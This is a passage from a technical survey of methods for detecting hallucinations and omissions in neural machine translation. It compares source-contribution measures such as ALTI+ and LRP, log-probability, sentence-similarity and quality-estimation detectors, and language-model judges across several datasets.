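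Dale and colleagues found that the scores of strongly detached hallucinations have two peaks, with both ALTI+ and Seq-Logprob. One peak is near the scores of fully detached hallucinations, and the other is near those of less severe errors, which are distributed much like the scores of correct translations. Dale and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the degree of detachment or only from the proportion of hallucinated tokens. If only the proportion mattered, and it varied smoothly, one would expect a single broad peak. Two peaks suggest two kinds of failure: one in which the network largely stopped using the source, and one in which it used the source but wrote something the source doesn't support.

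Another possible explanation is that some of the cases in the second peak are ordinary errors that another translator would not have called hallucinations. The two professional translators who labelled the data agreed much less about strong detachment than about full detachment, with kappa scores (which correct for chance agreement) of 0.45 and 0.89.

Simple checks can catch some hallucinations that ALTI+ may miss. Comparing the count of the most repeated four-word sequence in the translation with the count of the most repeated one in the source caught 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations in the data of Guerreiro and colleagues, with no false alarms. Some fully detached outputs are exact copies of the German source. ALTI+ may well miss these because copying can depend heavily on the source, but comparing the output with the source finds them.

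### False alarms in ordinary use

The 67.4% precision applies to data in which 118 of 3,415 translations, or 3.5%, are fully detached. Predicting precision on other data requires the false-positive rate, which is the share of translations that are not fully detached but that the detector still flags. Catching 90% of the 118 detached translations means about 106 correct flags. At 67.4% precision, the detector raises about 158 flags in total, so about 51 are false. Dividing by the 3,297 translations that are not fully detached gives a false-positive rate of 1.6%.

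If a share $p$ of translations is fully detached and $f$ is the false-positive rate, precision at 90% recall is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

If one translation in 1,000 is fully detached from its source, 5.5% of the translations the detector flags would be fully detached. Out of a million translations, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 fully detached ones and raise about 15,600 false alarms.

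The optimal-transport paper by Guerreiro and colleagues reports false-positive rates measured directly, which makes it possible to check the derivation:

| Detector | False-positive rate, derived from Dale et al. | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | False-positive rate, measured by Guerreiro et al. | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 1.6% | 5.5% | 2.15% | 4.0% |
| Seq-Logprob | 7.2% | 1.2% | 4.62% | 1.9% |
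| LaBSE | 1.4% | 6.2% | 0.52% | 15% |

ALTI+ is ahead of Seq-Logprob in both sets of figures, but by a factor of more than four in one and about two in the other. It is also level with LaBSE in one set but raises four times as many false alarms as LaBSE in the other. The papers' different hallucination counts may explain some of these differences, because there are so few fully detached cases that moving a handful of them across the threshold changes the rates considerably.

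One case in 1,000 is realistic for some systems and far too low for others. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used the repeated-sequence check on ALMA-7B-R, a language model adapted for translation. The check flagged 0.11% of translations from English into German and 2.53% of those into Chinese. Guerreiro and colleagues found that M2M models had average hallucination rates above 10% for language pairs with little training data. If 10% of translations were fully detached and the false-positive rate were still 1.6%, precision would be about 87%. But the false-positive rate may differ between languages, because normal source contribution varies so much.

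The false-positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary German–English text, because at least one of the ten detection methods used to select the labelled data had flagged even the correct translations as suspicious.

This selection also makes the comparison between ALTI+ and Seq-Logprob uneven, because Seq-Logprob was one of the ten methods and ALTI+ was not. The data therefore contains correct translations chosen for their low log-probability, which adds to Seq-Logprob's false alarms. But hallucinations with a normal log-probability were less likely to get into the data, which inflates Seq-Logprob's recall. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

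Setting the threshold on ordinary translations avoids part of the problem, because it fixes the number of flags in advance. A threshold at the lowest 0.4% of source contributions would flag about 4,000 of a million translations. If these included 900 of the 1,000 fully detached ones, precision would be 22.5%. It is unknown whether they would include that many, and finding out from the German–English data would require a random sample of ordinary translations.

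How much false alarms matter depends on what is done with the flagged translations. If a translator checks them, reading 18 sentences to find one hallucination is a lot of work. Many more false alarms are acceptable if the next step is automatic, such as generating several alternatives and choosing the best, and rarely makes a good translation worse.

### Eighteen translation directions

The German–English results come from one network and one language pair. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) allows a wider test of detectors, with translations in 18 directions from the smallest model in the NLLB family, which has 600 million parameters. Ten directions pair English with Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish. Six pair it with Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, which have much less training data. The last two are between Spanish and Yoruba, which were never paired in the model's training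 data.

Each direction has between 144 and 197 translations. Dale and colleagues picked some at random and the rest because one or more detectors, this time including ALTI+, gave them suspicious scores. Professional translators marked every hallucinated and omitted word and graded each translation as having no, small, partial or full hallucination. A detector's score is the share of translation pairs with different grades that it ranks in the right order. With two grades, this is the ordinary ROC AUC.

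*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores for every direction. It also introduces a detector, which is described below along with BLASER-QE and the attention-based method.

| Detector | English and high-resource languages | English and low-resource languages | Spanish and Yoruba | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| ALTI+ | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
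| Attention with optimal transport | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| OTTAWA | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Seq-Logprob is the steadier of the two established internal detectors. It beats ALTI+ in 12 of the 18 directions, including nine of the ten with high-resource languages. From German to English, it scores 0.90 and ALTI+ scores 0.80. ALTI+ was slightly ahead overall in the earlier German–English data, but that advantage did not carry over to a different network and different text.

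The averages exaggerate the gap, though. From English to Russian, ALTI+ scores 0.36, which is worse than guessing, and Seq-Logprob scores 0.95. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, 2024) reports only seven hallucinations among the 148 translations in this direction. With so few, a detector that guessed at random would have a standard error of about 0.11, so 0.36 is not reliable evidence that ALTI+ ranks translations in reverse. Without English–Russian, the overall averages are 0.77 for ALTI+ and 0.78 for Seq-Logprob, and the gap among high-resource languages shrinks from ten points to four.

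Several features of HalOmi put ALTI+ at a disadvantage. The ranking includes small and partial hallucinations, which tend to be hidden when source contribution is averaged over the whole translation. In most translation directions, the data also mixes clean sentences with online comments, which can be very short, but the detector compares raw averages rather than percentiles among translations of similar length.

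HalOmi is a weak test for oscillatory hallucinations because Dale and colleagues did not let NLLB repeat any sequence of four tokens, which must have prevented many of them. The choice of test data can also change the ranking of detectors. ALTI+ outperformed Seq-Logprob on translations that Dale and colleagues produced by weakening the network's cross-attention.

### Finding the hallucinated words

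The same contributions can mark individual words as suspicious if one skips the averaging. Dale and colleagues gave each token in HalOmi its own source contribution and gave each word the worst score among its tokens. They compared this with the log-probability of the token. Huang and colleagues report the better version of each method:

| Method | Hallucinated words, high-resource | Hallucinated words, low-resource | Omitted words, high-resource | Omitted words, low-resource |
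|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Log-probability | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| OTTAWA | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

ALTI+ is clearly better than log-probability at finding hallucinated words in high-resource languages, but worse at ranking whole sentences. This fits the view that averaging throws away much of what ALTI+ measures.

Dale and colleagues also tried a contrastive log-probability, which compares each token's probability with and without the source:

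$$\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},\varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is an empty source sentence. The difference is close to zero when the network would have produced the token without the source. For example, if "helpful" has a probability of 0.80 with the source and 0.75 without it, the difference is 0.06. In high-resource languages, this difference was a better sign of hallucinated words than ordinary log-probability. Computing it requires a second run of the network but no attribution method, so it is a useful cross-check on ALTI+.

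The two kinds of score lead to different mistakes. Log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the network has many plausible options. ALTI+ tends to flag the endings, where source contribution is often low anyway. Giving a word the score of its worst piece makes this second problem worse, because a correct word that the tokenizer splits into four pieces has several chances to be flagged. A logistic regression that combined the scores did noticeably better than either kind alone.

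### Finding omissions

Low source contribution does not help detect omissions. On HalOmi, ordinary ALTI+ averages 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and Seq-Logprob averages 0.56. A translation that leaves out half of the source can depend on the other half as much as a good translation depends on its whole source.

Dale and colleagues therefore transposed the calculation to measure how much the network used each source token, rather than how much each target token depends on the source, and averaged over the source. On translations without hallucinations, this version averages 0.77, the best result in their study. But it is poor at finding hallucinations, at 0.57, so detecting both problems requires both scores.

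In its simplest form, the transposed score adds up each source token's contributions to all target tokens. It is then the ordinary score multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{J}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_{t,i}=\frac{T}{J}\,s(x,y)$$

Suppose a source has 20 tokens, and a complete translation with 20 tokens has an average source contribution of 0.60. The ordinary and transposed scores are both 0.60. If the translation stops after eight tokens, the ordinary score may improve to 0.68, because source contribution tends to be highest near the beginning, while the transposed score falls to 0.27. Huang and colleagues note that many omissions in HalOmi are translations that ended too early. In such cases much of the signal may come from the translation being short, so a plain length ratio is worth trying as a baseline. Other ways of summarizing a source token's use, such as taking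 its largest contribution to any target token, would depend less on length.

The OTTAWA detector does slightly better on omissions, with 0.79. It compares LaBSE's vectors for individual words and matches each word either to a word in the other sentence or to an artificial "null" word. Translated words that match the null word suggest a hallucination, and source words that match it suggest an omission. Ordinary word aligners do worse with hallucinations because they assume that most words have a counterpart in the other sentence. If a network translates "cat" as "dog", these aligners tend to match the two words anyway.

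OTTAWA's two scores also distinguish hallucinations from omissions fairly well in high-resource languages, whereas LaBSE's sentence similarity is low for both. OTTAWA needs no access to the translation network, but ALTI+ is better at locating the affected words.

### Unusual attention patterns

Another internal detector looks for unusual distributions of cross-attention. Guerreiro and colleagues average the weights in the last decoder layer over all heads and target tokens to get one weight per source token. They then compare this distribution with others using optimal transport, which measures the least work needed to turn one into another.

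Two detectors compare a translation's distribution of weights over the source tokens with different references. The first uses a uniform distribution, and its score is half the sum of the absolute differences. For four source tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.45. The second uses the distributions for up to 1,000 good translations of similar length. Its distance increases with how far weight must move along the sentence to match the other distribution, and its score is the average distance to the four closest translations. A combined detector uses the first score if it is extremely high and the second otherwise.

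On the German–English data, the combined detector had an AUC of 0.872, against 0.843 for ALTI+ and 0.834 for Seq-Logprob. Most of its advantage over ALTI+ came from oscillatory hallucinations (0.857 against 0.714), while ALTI+ was slightly better on fully detached ones.

On HalOmi, the same method averages 0.53, barely better than guessing. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause, because Dale and colleagues' version came within 0.02 of the published AUC on the German–English data. They found that most heads in NLLB put about 75% of their attention on the end-of-sentence token, which could hide more informative differences. But removing this token did not help much, since the best of the eight variants they tried reached 0.55.

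Attention weights show where the decoder attended but not how much information it took. Hallucinations happened to have a recognizable pattern in the German–English network, but apparently they don't in NLLB. The method still averages about 0.70 for omissions, as one might expect, since an omission depends on which source tokens the network didn't use.

### Sentence similarity and quality estimation

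External detectors compare the source and the translation directly, without looking inside the translation network. How well they work depends on what the external model was trained to do. LaBSE was trained to rank the true translation of a sentence above wrong ones, and it was the only detector in the German–English study that put full hallucinations, partial hallucinations and other translations in a clear order. LASER, which was trained without such a ranking, did much worse. COMET-QE was trained to predict human ratings, using data with few very bad translations, and it could hardly separate hallucinations from lesser errors. CometKiwi, a newer model whose training data does include hallucinations, reached an AUC of 0.870 in the tests by Guerreiro and colleagues, compared with 0.702 for COMET-QE.

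An external model also has to handle the languages well. On HalOmi, LaBSE falls from 0.89 in high-resource directions to 0.66 in low-resource ones, and XNLI drops close to chance. BLASER-QE does best there, with 0.79. It builds on SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, and Huang and colleagues report that its developers tuned it on human ratings of about 123,000 translations from 62 language pairs. Dale and colleagues used ALTI+, Seq-Logprob and LaBSE to select suspicious translations for HalOmi, but not BLASER-QE. The data therefore contains no good translations chosen because BLASER-QE wrongly flagged them, which may slightly inflate its advantage.

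ALTI+ needs no knowledge of the languages beyond what the translation network has learned. It has the best average in the table for Spanish and Yoruba, but that average is only 0.66, which is a weak signal. For low-resource languages that BLASER-QE doesn't cover, internal detectors may be the only ones available.

### Language models as judges

Benkirane and colleagues asked eight large language models whether each translation in HalOmi contained a hallucination. They chose the prompts using German–English and tested on the other 16 directions. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no decisions and 0 for guessing.

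In high-resource translation directions, Llama3-70B scored 0.63 and BLASER-QE scored 0.46. In low-resource directions, Claude Sonnet was the best language model but scored only about the same as BLASER-QE. Between Spanish and Yoruba, Claude Opus scored 0.28 and BLASER-QE scored 0.11.

This comparison puts BLASER-QE at a greater disadvantage than the AUC does. A language model outputs yes or no, but BLASER-QE produces a number that needs a threshold, and Benkirane and colleagues also set that threshold on German–English. The threshold may be badly wrong for Kashmiri, even if BLASER-QE ranks the Kashmiri translations correctly. In low-resource directions, BLASER-QE missed many more hallucinations than Claude Sonnet, as one would expect if the threshold were too strict.

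Benkirane and colleagues did not test ALTI+ or Seq-Logprob, so their results don't show directly how language models compare with internal detectors. They also mention that some of the models may have seen HalOmi during training. On the other hand, all eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so these scores probably understate how well a language model can judge translations today. Calling a large model for every translation takes far more compute than reading a log-probability, but it could be practical for the few translations that a low-compute detector flags.

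### Detection in 2025 and 2026

More recent work relies mainly on external and specially trained detectors, and tests them on other data. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* used BLASER-QE both to build its training data and to measure the result, a 96% drop in hallucinations. A model trained this way might learn only to score well on BLASER-QE, so the paper repeated the measurement with the repeated-sequence check and found a 92% drop, although this check covers only repetitive hallucinations.

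*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) gave open language models a source sentence with two translations and asked which one contained a hallucination. A forced choice is easier to score than a yes-or-no decision, but it provides little information about false alarms, because the question presupposes that one of the two translations is bad. In ordinary use, nearly all translations are good.

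HalOmi covers few languages, so anyone working with another has to find or make labelled data. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, made such data for Sinhala-to-English translation by automatically corrupting human translations, for example by swapping names, changing numbers or replacing words with their opposites. They then trained a multilingual encoder to mark the corrupted words. On held-out sentences, the detector reached a sentence-level AUC of 0.970.

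That figure is weak evidence about natural hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues do not count a wrong name or number as a hallucination, and a similar detector trained on corrupted sentences was one of the worst in their German–English study. Most of the translations it flagged were correct.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tested whether their detector used the Sinhala source. All their corruptions were edits to the English text, so the detector might have learned only to recognize odd English. They ruled this out by shuffling or removing the source sentences, which reduced the AUC to chance. Other external detectors could use the same control, for example to check whether a language model acting as a judge compares the two sentences or only reacts to strange wording in the translation.

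## Patterns of source use when the total does not fall

Flagging translations by their total source contribution works only if the total falls when a network hallucinates. Weijia Xu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* and found that the total rose slightly in a set of English–Chinese hallucinations. The distribution of contributions across the source changed more clearly, with the network relying on few source tokens, and on much the same ones throughout the translation.

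Xu and colleagues compared three hypotheses. The Low Source Contribution Hypothesis predicts that the total source contribution is lower when a network hallucinates. Katherine Lee and colleagues introduced the Local Source Contribution Hypothesis in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). It predicts that a hallucinating network relies on a small subset of the source tokens. The Static Source Contribution Hypothesis predicts that the distribution of contributions over the source tokens hardly changes during translation, regardless of which tokens contribute or how many.

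### Hallucinations from disturbed sources

Natural hallucinations are scarce, so Xu and colleagues began by inducing them. They trained a standard Transformer on 18 million English–Chinese sentence pairs, then took 50,000 of those pairs and altered the English side by deleting characters at random, capitalizing the first letters of random words (title-casing), or inserting one token at the start of the sentence.

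A disturbed sentence counted as a case of hallucination only if it met three conditions. The translation of the original sentence had to be reasonable, with a BLEU score above 30 against the reference. The translation of the disturbed sentence had to score below 3 against the translation of the original. It also had to score below 50 against the disturbed source, which excluded copies. This left 623 cases from misspelling, 270 from title-casing and 1,307 from insertion. In one case, an English sentence about Republicans Abroad and convention delegates lost a few letters, and the network produced a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to delete comments.

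Xu and colleagues paired each hallucination with the same network's sound translation of nearly the same sentence. They also used only sources of 30 tokens and only the first 15 tokens of each output. The comparison therefore avoids most of the problems with position, length and translation direction that make raw source contributions hard to compare.

Xu and colleagues measured contributions with Voita and colleagues' version of LRP, again with α = 1. At each step, the average source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the sound translations. They call this "only slightly higher", but it is a noticeable difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and its direction is the opposite of what the Low Source Contribution Hypothesis predicts. The end-of-sentence token doesn't explain the difference, because its share of the source contribution was 10.8% in the hallucinations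 and 11.2% in the sound translations.

### Measuring concentration and staticity

To measure concentration, Xu and colleagues first calculate how much each source token contributes relative to the others, averaged over the translation:

$$\bar{R}(x_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n\,R_t(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_t(x_j)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of source tokens, $T$ is the number of target tokens, and $R_t(x_i)$ is the contribution of source token $i$ at step $t$. The values average 1 over the source. The high-contribution ratio is the share of source tokens whose value exceeds a threshold $\lambda_0$:

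$$r(\lambda_0)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:\bar{R}(x_i)>\lambda_0\}$$

A low ratio means that a few tokens account for most of the source's contribution.

Staticity measures how little the distribution changes over time. Cut the translation into $M$ consecutive segments of $k$ tokens, and let $\mathbf{a}_m$ be the average vector of source contributions in segment $m$. Staticity is the average cosine similarity between neighbouring segments:

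$$s_k=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\frac{\mathbf{a}_m\cdot\mathbf{a}_{m+1}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_m\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_{m+1}\rVert}$$

Contributions are never negative under these LRP rules, so staticity lies between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the source has three tokens, the translation has two segments of one token each, and the threshold for the ratio is 1.

| Pattern | First segment | Second segment | Total source contribution | Staticity | High-contribution ratio |
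|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves along the source | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.34 | 2/3 |
| Stays on one token | (0.7, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.7, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Stays on one token, less sharply | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Stays spread out | (0.27, 0.27, 0.26) | (0.27, 0.27, 0.26) | 0.8 | 1 | 2/3 |

In the first row, the dot product of the two vectors is 0.13 and each has a squared length of 0.38, so the cosine is 0.13/0.38, or 0.34. The total is 0.8 in every row, so a detector based on the total could not distinguish the patterns.

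The table also shows that the two measures overlap. The first and third patterns are equally sharp at each step, but the ratio falls from 2/3 to 1/3 because the third pattern stays on the same token. A low ratio can therefore be a side effect of high staticity. But high staticity doesn't always come with a low ratio, since contributions can be static without being concentrated, as in the last row.

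Xu and colleagues compared hallucinations with sound translations using standardized mean differences, which express the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They separated repetitive hallucinations, which contain more repeated word sequences than the source, from the other, more fluent ones.

| | Ratio, repetitive | Ratio, other | Staticity, repetitive | Staticity, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
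| LRP | −1.05 | −1.13 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 | 1.92 | −1.10 |

With LRP, source contributions were more concentrated and much more static in both kinds of hallucination. The concentration differences are somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest difference for each method. Repetition explains part of the staticity, as expected if a network that repeats a phrase also reuses the same source tokens. But the staticity difference of 2.16 for the other, more fluent hallucinations is still very large. Attention weights are misleading for these hallucinations, because both differences have the wrong sign.

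The hallucinating network relied heavily on the beginning of the source, whereas the sound translations relied more on the end. The pattern was the same after misspelling and title-casing, which affect words anywhere in the sentence, so an inserted first token attracting the contributions does not alone seem to explain it.

The concentration found with the high-contribution ratio may not contradict the random-prefix test by Voita and colleagues, in which source contributions were spread over many tokens. Voita and colleagues measured the spread at each step, while the ratio uses an average over the whole output. A sound translation can rely on few source tokens at each step and still look spread out on average, because those tokens change from step to step. Hallucinations could therefore be less concentrated than sound translations at each step but more concentrated overall. Measuring entropy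 at each step on the induced hallucinations would show whether the two results conflict.

### A classifier that does not use the total

Xu and colleagues then tested whether these patterns also occur in natural hallucinations. They built a neural network classifier with fewer than 400 parameters that takes as input the relative contributions $\bar{R}(x_i)$ of the first and last few source tokens and the staticity for several segment lengths. They trained a separate classifier for each language pair on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of them hallucinations induced by the same disturbances.

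Neither of the classifier's inputs contains the total source contribution. Doubling every source token's contribution would leave the relative contributions and the cosines unchanged. The classifier's results therefore show how much information the pattern holds by itself, but not whether the total rises or falls in natural hallucinations. Xu and colleagues report totals only for induced hallucinations.

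The test data came from text unlike the training data, because hallucinations are more common when translating such text. The German–English set has 423 translations of European Union legislation, and the English–Chinese set has 408 translations of TED talks. Most had low scores on BLEU, COMET or LASER, and the rest were chosen at random. Bilingual annotators labelled 189 of the German–English translations and 111 of the English–Chinese ones as fully or strongly detached hallucinations, meaning that large segments of the translation were unrelated to the source.

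| Detector | AUC, German–English | AUC, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with LRP | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Classifier with attention weights | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| LASER | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| XLM-R, trained on artificial hallucinations | 0.456 | 0.933 |
| COMET-QE | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| Network's own probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |

The LRP classifier has the highest AUC for both language pairs and also performs well when the domain changes. The same classifier does much worse with attention weights than with LRP. XLM-R, a multilingual encoder that Xu and colleagues trained on about 300,000 artificial examples, does well on the talks but worse than guessing on the legal text.

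The result for the network's own probability is surprising because Seq-Logprob had an AUC of 0.830 on the labelled German–English data of Guerreiro and colleagues. Xu and colleagues inspected examples and found that faithful translations with rare words could have low probabilities, while hallucinations made of frequent words could have high ones. They don't mention dividing the score by the translation's length, which may also matter. AUCs from these test sets are not comparable with those from the earlier German–English data, so the LRP classifier's 0.914 is not evidence that it is better than ALTI+.

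Most of the classifier's performance comes from staticity:

| Inputs | AUC, German–English | AUC, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Staticity only | 0.927 | 0.961 |
| Relative contributions only | 0.766 | 0.800 |

Removing the relative contributions slightly raises the German–English AUC but lowers F1, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold, from 0.812 to 0.744. Anyone adapting the method could start with staticity alone, which is simple to define and needs no information about particular source positions.

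### Errors and rare hallucinations

Incomprehensible translations whose phrases still correspond to the source caused the highest rate of false alarms, followed by incomplete translations. The classifier also missed some hallucinations in which the network mistranslated a long stretch of rare or unfamiliar words. In one example, a German clause in capital letters about the condition of goods sent for exhibition became "THAT THE WOULD BE CONSIDERED IN THE COMMUNITY, IN which YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE". Xu and colleagues attribute such cases to the unfamiliar words rather than to abnormal behaviour during translation. If the network was still drawing on successive parts of the source, its contributions would keep shifting and staticity would be low.

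Staticity may also miss exact copies of the source. Guerreiro and colleagues, in their study of optimal transport, found that attention in copied sentences runs mostly along the diagonal, from the first source token to the last, as it does in many good translations. Xu and colleagues excluded copies from their induced data, so their classifier was not trained on them.

As with ALTI+, most flags would be false alarms in ordinary use. For English–Chinese, the classifier caught 86% of the hallucinations with a precision of 88%, so it wrongly flagged about 14 of the 297 other translations, or 4.6%. If that rate held in text where one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination, fewer than 2% of the flagged translations would be hallucinations.

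Xu and colleagues therefore tested the detectors on 10,000 English news sentences, which are much closer to the training data. They translated the sentences into Chinese and inspected the 20 translations each detector ranked as most suspicious. The LRP classifier and XLM-R each found 9 hallucinations among their 20, and LASER found 7. These counts are too small to rank the detectors, but they show that the pattern is useful even when hallucinations are rare.

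Combining detectors worked better. Xu and colleagues set each detector to flag 1% of the translations and kept only those that two detectors both flagged. Two unrelated detectors would both flag about one translation in 10,000 by chance. LRP and LASER both flagged 9 translations, of which 8 were hallucinations (89% precision). LRP and XLM-R both flagged 12, of which 10 were hallucinations (83%). Nobody read the unflagged translations, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown. On the labelled German–English set, requiring LRP and LASER to agree gave 100% precision but caught only 46% of the hallucinations.

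### Why LRP and ALTI+ appear to disagree

In the data of Dale and colleagues, a low ALTI+ total identifies fully detached hallucinations very well. It is hard to reconcile this with a total that rises under LRP, but the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Voita et al. | Ferrando et al. | Dale et al. | Xu et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | LRP | ALTI+ | ALTI+ | LRP |
| What the researchers disturbed | Whole prefix | Prefix | Nothing | Source |
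| Cases | Random prefixes, no new translations | Induced | Natural | Induced |
| Languages | English–French | German–English | German–English | English–Chinese |
| Length | Fixed | Varied | Varied | Source of 30 tokens, first 15 output tokens |
| Source contribution | Lower | Lower | Lower when fully detached | Higher by about 0.1 |

The LRP rules can give the source a large share even when it adds very little. Suppose that in one cross-attention block the residual is (3, −3) and the source adds (0.1, 0.1), making the sum (3.1, −2.9). Ignoring layer normalization, ALTI+ gives the source a contribution of 0, because its vector is no closer to the output than a vector of zeros. If each component has half of the relevance, LRP with α = 1 gives the source 0.52, because the source supplies the only positive term in the second component and so gets all of that component's relevance. A hallucinating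 network could therefore have a low total under ALTI+ and a high one under LRP. It is unknown whether this happens often enough in real networks to matter. It can't fully explain why the total does not fall, because the same LRP rules showed a large fall in the random-prefix test.

**Disturbed source or disturbed prefix.** An unrelated or damaged prefix doesn't fit the source from the outset. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the network wrote the whole prefix itself, and they suggest that this difference may explain why their result differs from that of Voita and colleagues. This explanation fits those two studies, but the network also wrote the prefixes in the natural hallucinations that Dale and colleagues examined, and the totals for those hallucinations were low.

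**Natural or induced hallucinations.** In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from artificially disturbing the input might not transfer to natural hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues applied the same three kinds of disturbance to larger, multilingual M2M networks (418 million to 12 billion parameters) translating out of English. None of the networks hallucinated in any of the five high-resource languages. The rising total may therefore reflect a kind of failure that mainly affects smaller networks trained on one language pair.

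That study cannot show whether total source contribution falls in natural hallucinations, because Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+ to find the detached ones. They included only cases with low source contribution, so finding it in those cases is not independent evidence.

Xu and colleagues perturbed sentences from the network's own training data. If the network had partly memorized the correct translations, it could have continued them from the prefix with less help from the source. The sound translations used for comparison would then have unusually low source contributions, making those of the hallucinations look high. This explanation is speculative, but repeating the experiment with sentences from outside the training data would test it.

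English–Chinese translation often requires more reordering than English–French, which could affect how contributions change during translation. The limit of 15 output tokens might also hide a fall later in the translation, but it can't explain why the total was higher at the beginning. Alternatively, length could have affected the ALTI+ result, because Dale and colleagues compared translations of different lengths without adjusting for it.

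The difference between partial and full hallucinations is not enough to explain the conflict either. Mixing the two would make the average total fall less, but it would not by itself make it rise.

A low total and a concentrated pattern can occur in the same hallucinations. On the natural German–English data, the detector by Guerreiro and colleagues that compares attention weights with a uniform distribution had an AUC of 0.964 for fully detached hallucinations, close to that of ALTI+. Attention weights are not contributions, and the detector did much worse on strongly detached hallucinations (0.722). Still, the result suggests that many fully detached translations have both properties. The conflict is therefore about whether the total falls, and the evidence for staticity could be right either way.

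### Testing both methods on the same hallucinations

None of the four studies compared above ran both LRP and ALTI+ on the same hallucinations, but the materials to do so are public. They include implementations of both methods, the labelled German–English data and the network that produced it, and Xu and colleagues' code, test sets and networks.

The natural German–English data is the best place to start testing LRP, because the source contribution measured by ALTI+ is already known to fall there. LRP would need about 22 backward passes per translation, or some 75,000 for all 3,415 translations, which is manageable for a network with 77 million parameters. Adjusting for length, or comparing only translations of similar length, would also show how much of the ALTI+ result depends on length.

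The second step is to run ALTI+ on the induced English–Chinese pairs, and both methods on the two natural test sets that Xu and colleagues labelled. To save computation, their classifier used at most 40 source tokens and traced relevance through only the ten most recent target tokens. Measuring the total properly would mean removing both limits.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| LRP rises and ALTI+ falls on the same hallucinations | The attribution method |
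| Both rise on induced hallucinations and fall on natural ones | The way the hallucinations arose |
| Both rise for English–Chinese and fall for German–English, including on natural hallucinations | The language pair or the particular network |
| Both fall for natural hallucinations, but only before adjusting for length | Differences in length |

The same runs could show whether staticity also works with ALTI+. Strongly detached hallucinations would be the most useful test cases, since the ALTI+ total is weak at detecting them. If their source contributions are static even when the total is normal, adding staticity would fix one of the ALTI+ detector's main weaknesses with little extra computation.

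## What low source contribution says about the cause of a failure

A low source contribution suggests a simple story, in which the network stopped using the source and made something up. The story contains three claims:

1. Low source contribution accompanies hallucination.
2. When source contribution is low, the network did not use the source.
3. The network hallucinated because it did not use the source.

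Scoring labelled translations can establish the first claim, and the ALTI+ results do so convincingly for fully detached German–English translations. An attribution score is weaker evidence for the second claim and hardly any evidence for the third, because both depend on what would have happened with a different source, or with a network that used the source more. Attribution methods only divide up the prediction the network actually made. Testing the second and third claims requires intervening by changing the source or the network and examining the new output.

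### Why a small share can still matter

The source's share of a prediction does not measure how much the source can change that prediction. Suppose the prefix gives "cat" and "dog" a logit of 5 each, and the source adds 0.5 to "cat". The source supplies only 9% of the winning logit (0.5 of 5.5), but without it the two words would be tied. ALTI+ can even assign zero contribution to a source vector that opposes the output, although removing that vector would change the result.

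The source also affects each word indirectly, through the prefix. The network produced "Look around" because of the German sentence, so if those two words make "you" likely, the source is partly responsible. LRP and ALTI+ treat the prefix as given and measure only what the source adds at the current step. A word can therefore have a low source contribution even though the network would never have produced it for another source sentence.

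### Removing or replacing the source

The most direct test of whether the network used the source is to take it away. The contrastive log-probability that Dale and colleagues used to find hallucinated words does this with an empty source. An empty sentence is an odd input for a translation network, though, so its prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Replacing the source with $K$ unrelated sentences $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$ avoids that problem:

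$$d_t=\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x^{(k)})$$

If $d_t$ is close to zero, the network would assign the token about equal probability after the same prefix with any of those sources. The replacement sources are ordinary text, but their mismatch with the prefix is still unusual.

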